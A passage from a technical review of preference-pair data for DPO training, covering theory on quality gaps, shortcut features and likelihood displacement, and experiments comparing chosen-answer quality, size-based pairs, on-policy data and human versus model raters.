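To move a model from using bullet points in 30% of its answers to 60%, with $\beta=1$ and the model's own answers as the chosen ones, a developer would need rejected answers that use bullet points about 11% of the time. So in theory the best quality gap is the one that matches how far the model should move, not the widest or narrowest possible. Developers usually can't apply the formula directly, because they would already need to know the desired model's probabilities.

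Pan and colleagues give another argument for prioritizing the chosen answers. Suppose two sets of rejected answers differ only in how often they contain something that chosen answers rarely do, such as gibberish. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for gibberish is then low with either set, so the trained model comes out much the same. This is a good reason not to keep making rejected answers worse, but it doesn't apply to traits that both kinds of answer have. In the table, lowering the rejected share from 30% to 20% moves the result from 60% to 72%.

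The target reading is most accurate when the rejected answers change during training. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. To a first approximation, lowering the probability of random samples of the model's own answers has no net effect on average, so this training is close to SFT on the chosen answers, plus a pull back towards the reference model. In the example, replacing $\pi_l$ with the model itself gives a resting point of about 57% with $\beta=0.1$. Once the model uses bullet points nearly as often as the chosen answers do, the pairs teach it little more about them. If the rejected answers are fixed, the contrast between them and the chosen answers doesn't shrink. The online DPO used for Apertus 1.5 differs from both versions because the model writes both answers, so the chosen ones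 change too.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

The formula gives the ideal result for one prompt at a time. It doesn't explain how a model could become more accurate in general by learning from two less accurate models. Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, a much simpler model.

In this setup, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label is yes or no. A model is an arrow $\theta$ in the same $d$-dimensional space, and it outputs yes if $x$ points within 90 degrees of $\theta$. A perfect arrow $\theta^*$ always gives the correct label. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. For example, an angle of 36 degrees gives 80% accuracy.

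Two teachers label every input, and the student learns to prefer the label from the better teacher, $\theta_c$, to the label from the worse one, $\theta_r$. Where the teachers agree, the pair cancels out. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The better teacher points more nearly towards $\theta^*$, so this difference has a part that points towards $\theta^*$ as well, even if both teachers are poor. The rest of $v$ reflects the teachers' mistakes. Training helps at first if

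$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle\;>\;0$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. The arrows $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are at right angles to $\theta^*$, in other words their errors. The useful first term grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The second term does harm when the teachers' errors line up with the student's own.

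In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the harmful term is usually small. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of such teachers can improve the student.

The improvement may be tiny. If the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the best accuracy the student can reach is about 80.2%. Training also has to stop in time, because a student trained forever would end up pointing along $v$, with an accuracy of about 57%, below either teacher. The theorem therefore explains why training on weak pairs can improve a student, but not the size of the gains that Geng and colleagues report for language models.

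The assumption about errors is also doubtful for language models. The theorem assumes that teachers are drawn at random, but real teachers and students have learned from much of the same web text and probably share many mistakes. The proof also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, without the factor that shrinks the update on pairs the model already separates.

### Surface features that give away the label

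Even when the larger of two models usually writes the better answer, the two also differ in habits that have nothing to do with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well one such habit predicts which answer a dataset marks as chosen. Suppose one fixed model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, and bullet points appear in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers. Someone who sees only the bullet points can guess that the answer with them is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both answers or neither have them. If $p_c$ is the larger share, the guess is right with probability

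$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

If $p_r$ is larger, picking the answer without bullet points works equally well, so the general accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$. For example, if 60% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected answers have bullet points, only the chosen answer has them in 48% of pairs. In another 44%, both answers have them or neither does, and a coin toss is right half the time. Checking only for bullet points therefore identifies the chosen answer in 70% of pairs.

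Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because the habit stays the same. An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points 40 percentage points more often than the smaller one in mathematics answers, and 40 percentage points less often in an equal number of chat answers. Bullet points then don't predict which answer in a pair came from the larger model across the whole dataset, but they predict it with 70% accuracy within each subject. The prompt reveals the subject, so a language model could learn a separate rule for each.

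A varied pool of models weakens the clue because the difference $p_c-p_r$ changes from pair to pair, and only its average matters. If half of the pairs have shares of 60% and 20% and the other half have 20% and 60%, the average difference is zero and the guess is no better than chance. The pool must vary within each subject, not just across the whole dataset. Variety also doesn't remove habits that better models share. If stronger models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label in a pool of any size, as it will if the judge favors long answers.

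The loss falls whenever the model separates the two answers, whatever feature it uses, and bullet points are much easier to detect than a mistake in step four of a proof. The model could therefore learn the habit instead of the quality, though a predictable label doesn't prove that it does. Curci and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts when they trained on pairs from only two models. This is compatible with Geng and colleagues' theorem, since the direction $v$ contains everything that distinguishes the two teachers, and the part unrelated to accuracy can dominate if training goes on too long.

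### Where the assumptions fail

Independence matters a great deal for the ratio formula. In real datasets, a judge usually compares several answers to one prompt and a developer then pairs them, so the rejected answer depends on the chosen one. Take the same shares of 60% and 20%, with $\beta=1$:

- If bullet points never appear in both answers of a pair, the answer with bullet points wins in 60% of pairs and loses in 20%. These odds of three to one bring the model to 56%.
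- If the answers are independent, the odds are six to one and the model reaches 72%.
- If every rejected answer with bullet points is paired with a chosen answer that also has them, a plain answer never beats one with bullet points, and the ideal model always uses them.

The overall shares of a trait in the chosen and rejected answers are therefore not enough to predict the result. Curci and colleagues also assume independence, but their formula holds without that assumption. The accuracy of the guess depends only on how much more often the answer with bullet points wins than loses, and that difference is 40 percentage points in all three cases.

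Other theorists avoid the assumption by starting from the odds that one answer beats another. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives the ideal model from those odds, raised to the power $1/\beta$, provided that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) covers preferences that may not fit a single scale of quality. A single best model still exists in that case, but it generally has no explicit formula, and it depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons.

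Real training also stops well short of the ideal result, because developers make a limited number of small updates. According to Pan and colleagues, developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. At 0.1, reaching the ideal result with the independent pairs in the example would multiply the odds of bullet points by $6^{10}$, or about 60 million. The formula is therefore better at predicting which traits will become more common than at predicting their exact shares. The exact match at 60% is also less relevant than it looks, since it requires a $\beta$ at least ten times the usual value.

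Pan and colleagues also present a theorem that cannot hold as stated for a neural network. According to the theorem, DPO leaves the probability of an answer unchanged if the answer never appears in the data, and they conclude that DPO can't promote good answers that the dataset lacks. Their proof treats each answer's score as independent of the others. In a network, all answers share the same parameters, so changing one answer's score changes others. If the theorem were true of networks, preference training would be almost useless, because users rarely ask for an answer that appears word for word in the training data.

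Kim and colleagues prove a similar result but also test what happens in a real model. After one training step on a single pair, unrelated answers barely changed in probability, while an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. They also prove the weaker claim that the DPO loss alone doesn't determine the probabilities of answers outside the data, and this does hold up. Those probabilities depend on how the network generalises, so a preference pair can teach a model something that neither answer demonstrates.

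### How DPO can make both answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more. Suppose both answers start at 10%, and training brings the chosen one down to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss has fallen because the chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, but 14.5 percentage points have gone to other answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that, in the limiting case, a model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0% minimises the loss as fully as a model that always gives the chosen answer.

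This happens often. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on it. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues reproduced it with one prompt and one-word answers, so neither long answers nor conflicts between training examples are needed to cause it. When they trained a small OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

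In Razin and colleagues' explanation, a model picks a word by comparing its internal state with a vector, or list of numbers, for each word in its vocabulary. DPO moves the state towards the vector for "No" and away from the one for "Never". Because the two vectors are similar, subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including the negative meaning, and what remains can fit "Yes" better than "No". The same happens with longer answers when the model represents the chosen and rejected ones in similar ways. The researchers therefore propose measuring that similarity and removing the most similar pairs, which worked better in their safety test than adding an SFT term to the loss.

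Pushing down an answer that was already unlikely causes a related problem. A model's probabilities must add up to 1, so any probability the rejected answer loses must go elsewhere. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that most of it goes to the output the model already favoured, while other alternatives can lose probability too. This "squeezing effect" is stronger when the rejected answer was less likely. Off-policy answers may therefore carry more risk, because a model often assigns low probability to another model's wording. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes reducing the effect by weakening the downward push once a rejected answer is very unlikely.

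The chosen answer's probability can fall without harm. A request for a summary has thousands of possible good answers, and a model that learns what makes a summary good may spread its probability over many of them. Won and colleagues argue that this often happens in general instruction-following, where an improvement involves many qualities at once. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers grows whether or not the fall is harmful, so developers also have to check what the model writes instead.

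## Experiments on preference pairs: good answers, large gaps, and who wrote them

In theory, a model can learn from a preference pair both by imitating the chosen answer and by learning how it differs from the rejected one. A developer with a limited budget needs to know whether to pay for better chosen answers or for larger gaps between the two. Four groups have each tested this by keeping the starting model and prompts fixed and training on different answers. Their conclusions conflict, partly because they changed and measured different things.

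### Changing one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with an open reward model and sorted them into five tiers from best to worst. They then ran DPO on different combinations of tiers, three times each. The table gives average results. The win rate is from a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

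| Chosen | Rejected | Gap in reward score | Win rate | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before DPO) | | | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
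| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. Both changes widen the quality gap between the two answers, so neither comparison isolates one factor. But training on pairs of best and high answers gave a win rate almost eight points higher than training on pairs of low and worst answers, despite the narrower gap, so the gap can't be the main cause. On GSM8K, all seven combinations scored within about two points of each other.

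Another experiment better separated the effect of the chosen answers' quality from that of the gap. With the chosen answers unchanged, swapping in worse rejected answers widened the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 and raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0. In a second group of pairs, widening the gap from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate much more, from 24.3 to 33.0 with the gap held near 3.5 and from 21.3 to 28.4 with the gap held near 1.4.

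Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from widening the gap while holding the quality of the chosen answers constant. But the chosen answers in the wider-gap sets also had higher reward scores, by 1.4 and 0.6 points, so the gains of about one point are a fairer estimate of the effect of a wider gap.

The group also tried further SFT on the best answers alone. The win rate reached 35.8, almost the same as with DPO, which used the best answers as chosen and the worst as rejected. But DPO did better on TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1), IFEval (77.4 against 74.1) and MMLU (64.8 against 61.6). Imitating the best answers was therefore enough to get nearly all of the gain in win rate, while the rejected answers helped with truthfulness, following exact instructions and knowledge. When the current model wrote the rejected answers during training, the results were close to those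 of SFT, as the theory predicts.

Results were weaker on a smaller set of 4,603 Open Assistant prompts. Higher-quality chosen answers raised the win rate from 15.2 to 20.9, but every combination lowered the IFEval score, from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7. All these experiments measured quality by one reward model's score. AlpacaEval's judge probably scores some of the same kinds of answers highly, which would make the quality of chosen answers look more important on that test than on the others.

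### Pairs in which both answers are weak

Geng and colleagues asked whether a model could improve by training on answers no better than its own. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model that Arena users rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, from 2023. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1 and its IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9. DPO on the same pairs raised the average to 64.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, SFT lowered the average from 57.8 to 54.0 and DPO raised it to 59.0.

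DPO might improve a model whatever the pairs contain, so the group ran controls with the order reversed. In the experiment with bold headings, training the model to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the number of headings per answer from 5.9 to 81.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the model wrote 6.1, and when the labels were reversed, it wrote 1.1. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the number to 4.4. The direction of the pairs clearly mattered, but 81 headings per answer was not a real improvement. The model had put almost every word in bold because nothing in the pairs indicated an upper limit.

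The other control used whole answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the chosen answers to 50,000 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. Training the larger model to prefer its own answers raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. These differences are small but consistent with the headings.

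Geng and colleagues then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3. They started from the same SFT model as Pan's group and used the Tülu 3 team's prompts. A small model wrote every chosen answer, the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected answer, and no judge compared them. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen writer's own average | Student's average after DPO |
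|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | | 63.0 |

The GPT-4o ratings for the original pairs had cost about $10,000, and many of the answers came from models with 70 billion parameters or more. Writing the answers with the 3-billion-parameter model took about 6% of the computation. The student also outscored its teachers on individual tasks. After training on the Llama pairs, its GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, compared with 75.7 for the model that wrote the chosen answers.

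The 0.4-point lead over Tülu 3's data is best treated as a tie, because it comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval and the group reports the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 team did. AlpacaEval also accounts for more than a third of the total gain over SFT. But mathematics scores rose by 7 to 11 points, and the preferences of AlpacaEval's judge can't explain that increase.

Labeling pairs by model size worked about as well as using a judge here. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels in 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels.

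### How wide a gap, and how good a chosen answer

Geng and colleagues tested what limits this method by making all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The student's benchmark average rose with the gap between the two models' ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's own pairs also had a larger gap than that, which helps explain the tie.

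Two of the 21 sets made the student worse than it had been after SFT. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. The group suspects that the student was learning to avoid answers that were better than any it wrote itself.

The chosen answers also had to reach a minimum quality, roughly the student's own level. Answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, whose benchmark average was 11.4 points below the student's, helped, but less than expected from the gap between chosen and rejected answers. Once the chosen answers matched the student's level, better ones added little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter one. For each model that wrote chosen answers, the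 group counted only the most successful pairing with a model that wrote rejected ones. The largest model had six possible pairings and the 1.5-billion-parameter model had one, so this selection may exaggerate the penalty for weak chosen answers, but it can't have caused the levelling-off.

The two groups' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening an already clear gap does little. They disagree about whether improving the chosen answers keeps helping, probably in large part because they tested different ranges of answer quality. Many UltraFeedback answers come from 2023 models, so the lower tiers that Pan's group used were probably worse than the student's own answers. Geng's group also found that chosen quality matters in that range. This explanation is hard to confirm because Pan's group doesn't report a score for the student's own answers.

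The effect of chosen quality appears larger in win rates than in benchmark averages. Across the three weak datasets in the last table, the AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 15.8 to 36.1, while the average over all benchmarks ranged only from 59.3 to 63.4. Even the least successful UltraFeedback pairs that Pan's group tried raised the win rate from 12.7 to 21.3.

### Pairs from only two models

In October 2026 Curci and colleagues reported much worse results with size-based pairs. They took the preference data made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts and had two models rewrite all the answers, always marking the larger model's answer as chosen. They tested five pairs of models separately. The table shows the change in the OLMo 2 1B SFT model's average over four benchmarks, from a starting point of 38.75.

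| Source of the answers | Change in average |
|---|---|
| Original data (many models and a judge) | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 |
| Mean of the five pairs | −0.14 |

Four other student models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, also gained more from the original data than from the average single pair, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

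The group blames shortcuts, meaning habits of the two writers that reveal which answer was chosen. During training, the students told chosen from rejected answers more reliably with single-pair data than with the original data, by a margin of about 27%, but their benchmark scores barely changed. In the Qwen3 and Gemma pairs, the chosen answer was the longer one 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data.

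Length can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo pairs had almost no length difference and did no better. Curci and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and numbered lists, in answers to GSM8K problems. For one OLMo pair, the classifier ranked a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time, and for another pair of models it did so every time. Formatting was therefore an easy shortcut for telling the answers apart, but the group did not remove these features and train again to test whether the shortcut caused the poor results.

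They tested the idea indirectly by adding more writers, still without a judge. One set drew on seven models, most of which had appeared in the single pairs. The other drew on nine models, which they ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores. They did not try either set on OLMo 2 1B. The table shows changes in the other students' averages over seven benchmarks.

| Student | Average single pair | Best single pair | Seven models | Nine models | Original data |
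|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The seven-model set is the better test of variety, and it beat the average single pair by at most 0.4 points. The nine-model set did better with three students, recovering between a sixth and two-fifths of the loss. But it also added answers from new models, so quality changed along with variety. Much of its gain came from IFEval. With Qwen1.5 4B, the IFEval score rose by 9.1 points while the GSM8K score fell by 3.1.

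For two of the four students, the best single pair beat the nine-model set. A developer could not have known in advance which pair that would be, so a varied pool may be the safer choice. For the first three students, the nine-model set was not a substitute for the original data. The original data also used a judge that could reject a large model's answer when it was wrong, and these experiments can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the extra writers.

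### Why size-based pairs worked in one study and not the other

The two most comparable experiments are Curci's on OLMo 2 1B and a smaller one by Geng and colleagues on OLMo 2 7B. Both groups took their prompts from OLMo 2's preference data, used the length-normalised DPO loss and tried the same two values of $\beta$. The gains below are averages over the four tests used in both experiments, though the versions of those tests differed slightly.

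| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Student | OLMo 2 7B after SFT | OLMo 2 1B after SFT |
| Writers | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | five pairs from three families |
| Gain from original data | +7.0 | +4.8 |
| Gain from size-based pairs | +6.1 | −0.1 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 128 |
| Number of updates | about 3,000 or more | 1,000 |
| Result reported | best of five seeds | settings chosen on separate tests |

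The choice of benchmarks can't explain a six-point difference on the same four tests, and picking the best of five seeds probably doesn't explain it either. Student size is an obvious possible explanation, but Curci and colleagues also got little from size-based pairs with students of 7 and 8 billion parameters. However, those students gained less than two points from the original data, so they had a smaller gain to lose.

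Training settings probably account for some of it. High learning rates badly damaged Curci's students when they trained on single pairs, so the group moved to lower ones. Geng and colleagues used similarly low rates but made at least three times as many updates. A student that gets only 1,000 very small updates may not change enough to improve much. Curci's group also ran some of the single-pair experiments before extending its search to lower rates, which puts those results at a disadvantage.

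The models that wrote the answers also differed, less obviously, in whether their rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones. In the Qwen 2.5 answers that Geng's group collected for Tülu 3's prompts, rejected answers averaged 776 tokens and chosen ones 709. Small models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit, and the student learns something useful when such an answer is rejected. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that hit the limit, and their Qwen3 and Gemma pairs instead consistently signaled to the student that longer answers are better.

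Answers too good for the student might also have contributed to the lower scores. OLMo 2 1B scored 51.9 on GSM8K after SFT. In the three pairs that lowered its average, the writer of the rejected answers scored 67.5 or more, so training pushed the student away from answers better than its own. Geng's group saw similar harm with the largest Qwen models. But the two OLMo pairs gave Qwen2 1.5B, which scored 53.4, its best single-pair results, so the explanation doesn't hold generally.

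Neither group trained a student on the other's pairs, which would tell us more than any of these comparisons. The Olmo 3 team's results are some further evidence that the method can work at 7 billion parameters. In their experiments, size-based pairs did about as well as judged pairs, and the two together did better than either alone.

### Answers from the model in training

The pairs in these experiments came mostly from other models. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, compared such off-policy pairs with on-policy ones, in which the student writes both answers. Both kinds used the same prompts, and the off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback. A ranking model called PairRM chose the better answer in every pair. Each student went through two rounds of DPO, in all four sequences of off-policy and on-policy pairs.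 The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

| Training | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B after SFT | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
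| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama 3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from other models' answers, while Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much from its own. After Zephyr had trained on other models' answers, its own answers helped it more than theirs did, raising its win rate by another 12.5 points.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model seldom writes anything the rater likes, so it learns little from comparing its own answers and needs varied answers from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model can write good answers and gains more from comparing high-quality ones, including its own. On this account, Llama 3 Instruct began in the second stage because Meta had already trained it as an assistant. Zephyr reached that stage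 after one off-policy round, and Phi-2 never reached it.

To separate quality and variety from authorship, the group also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama 3, whose answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own answers (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback's (12.7). After an off-policy round, they added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback pairs added only 3.0. So UltraFeedback's advantage in the first round had little to do with who wrote the answers.

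The experiment doesn't show whether a beginner model needs variety or wide gaps in quality. Two answers by the same model are usually closer in quality than two answers by different models, so both the Llama 3 pairs and the on-policy pairs probably had narrower gaps.

The group also offers a test for deciding which data to use. For each prompt, PairRM compares each of two student answers with each of two off-policy answers. If the student wins more than half of the comparisons across all prompts, on-policy pairs should work better. Llama 3 won 62%, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%, all in line with the first-round results. After its off-policy round, Zephyr won 66%, again in line with the results.

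The test failed for Zephyr after an on-policy round. Zephyr won 58% of PairRM's comparisons, yet off-policy pairs then added 8.5 points and on-policy pairs 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of the on-policy answers, which had a 46% win rate in a separate, length-controlled comparison. But PairRM's comparisons were also supposed to measure quality, so the two measures disagree. The test doesn't measure variety. In effect, a developer who follows it uses whichever answers the rater scores higher, which is close to what Pan's group recommends.

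The conclusions are further limited by their reliance on PairRM, which was used both to label every pair and to determine each student's stage. The stages therefore depend on one model's preferences. The researchers accept that the same student could be in different stages with different sets of off-policy answers. In further experiments, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B did better with off-policy pairs, as the stage test predicted, but Pythia's win rate never rose above 3%, which is too low to support much of a conclusion.

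AlpacaEval was also the only measure of success. Pan and colleagues used more benchmarks when they replaced the rejected answers in 10% of their pairs with the student's own answers. When the chosen answers were good, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2, but TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Replacing 20% instead of 10% brought no further improvement.

With poorer chosen answers, they report that the win rate rose from 25.8 to 27.7. The starting figure seems to come from a set with slightly worse chosen answers. Compared with the matching set, which scored 26.7, the gain is only one point. This smaller gain strengthens their conclusion that the student's own answers cannot replace good chosen ones.

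### Choosing answers for a new set of pairs

A developer should first compare candidate chosen answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the candidates are clearly worse, the pairs may still help, but money is best spent on finding better answers. Once the candidates are about as good as the model's own answers, paying for much stronger ones is likely to raise win rates more than scores in mathematics or knowledge. If the model's own answers are better, the pairs should include them. A model fresh from SFT may reach that point after one round of training on other models' answers.

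The quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers needs to be clear, but it does not need to be as wide as possible. About half a point on a five-point scale was enough for an 8-billion-parameter student model, and a judge can estimate the gap from a sample without rating every pair. Pairs are risky when even the rejected answer is far better than the model could write, particularly if the two answers are close in quality.

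Labelling answers by model size is a reasonable way to start when judging is expensive, but developers should check the pairs for shortcuts. If a simple classifier can pick out the chosen answers within one subject from length and formatting alone, the developer should add answers from more models, filter the pairs or use a judge. The learning rate also needs tuning for each set, because a rate that suits judged pairs from many models can ruin a student model trained on pairs from two. Such trials are practical, since Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 pairs in four to six hours on one H100 server.

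## Who ranks the responses, and what the rankings reward

The experiments on preference pairs mostly used the labels as given. In most datasets, though, a volunteer, a paid specialist or another model had to decide which answer was better. These raters make mistakes and have preferences of their own. If they slightly favor long answers or a certain turn of phrase across thousands of labels, models trained on those labels can learn to write that way.

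### People and model judges as raters

In early comparisons, preference data labelled by models gave better results than data labelled by people. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with DPO separately on each of 14 public preference datasets. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 over six kinds of test. UltraFeedback, rated by GPT-4, raised the average to 61.0. The best human-labelled set, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with about 160,000 pairs, raised it to 58.1.

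The datasets also differed in their prompts, answers and size. The closest to a fair comparison is between two sets from one project, AlpacaFarm. Neither set changed the model's average score much. The average was 56.9 after training on GPT-4's labels and 56.2 after training on human labels, although the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs.

How raters scored answers also seems to have mattered. HelpSteer, whose human raters scored several qualities of each answer separately, worked as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs. UltraFeedback worked slightly better when Ivison and colleagues averaged its separate ratings than when they used its single overall score.

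More recent work on reward models gives a more favourable picture of human raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of responses that people labelled for NVIDIA. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. Three to five people compared each pair on a six-step scale and wrote a short reason. They could search the web but could not use a language model.

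The team then trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model on several datasets. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer in RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two tests made of pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Training data | Raters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | People | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | People | 82.4 | 69.4 |
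| HelpSteer2 | People | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and models | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | People and models | 73.6 | 64.9 |

HelpSteer2, the 2024 predecessor, beat Skywork-Preference with about 9,000 pairs, compared with about 80,000 in Skywork-Preference. But these datasets, too, differ in more than who rated them.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closer to isolating the effect of who does the rating. They started with one reward model and one pool of unverified public pairs, and had either language models or people check the labels before adding the pairs to the training data. Checking by models raised the average score on reward-model tests by 0.1 points, and checking by people raised it by 2.3.

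A second experiment changed what the human raters had to work with. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What the raters could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a model's notes on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 |

Unaided people improved the score by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, since the three batches of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points. Most of the human advantage appeared only when raters looked up facts and had code run, so the experiment supports the value of careful checking more than the value of human taste. A model judge that could also search and run code might close much of the gap, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

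Judges have also improved a lot. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better answer 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, now an old model, reached 86.2% at its highest setting. The gain of 0.1 points therefore reflects the judges of early 2025 or before.

On PPE Preference, a test based on real people's choices, GPT-4o acting as a judge agreed with the person 67.7% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%. OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They compared different pairs of responses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between AI judges and people is the kind people have with each other about which answer is better.

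Wang and colleagues report far higher agreement among their raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated this figure after keeping only the three closest judgments for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart, so it measures how clean the final data is rather than how often people agree.

The strongest argument for model judges is cost. HelpSteer3 needed at least 120,000 judgments from more than 6,400 people, whereas GPT-4o rated the much larger Tülu 3 set for about $10,000. A model judge also applies the same written criteria to every pair, and the choice of judge hardly mattered in the Tülu 3 trials.

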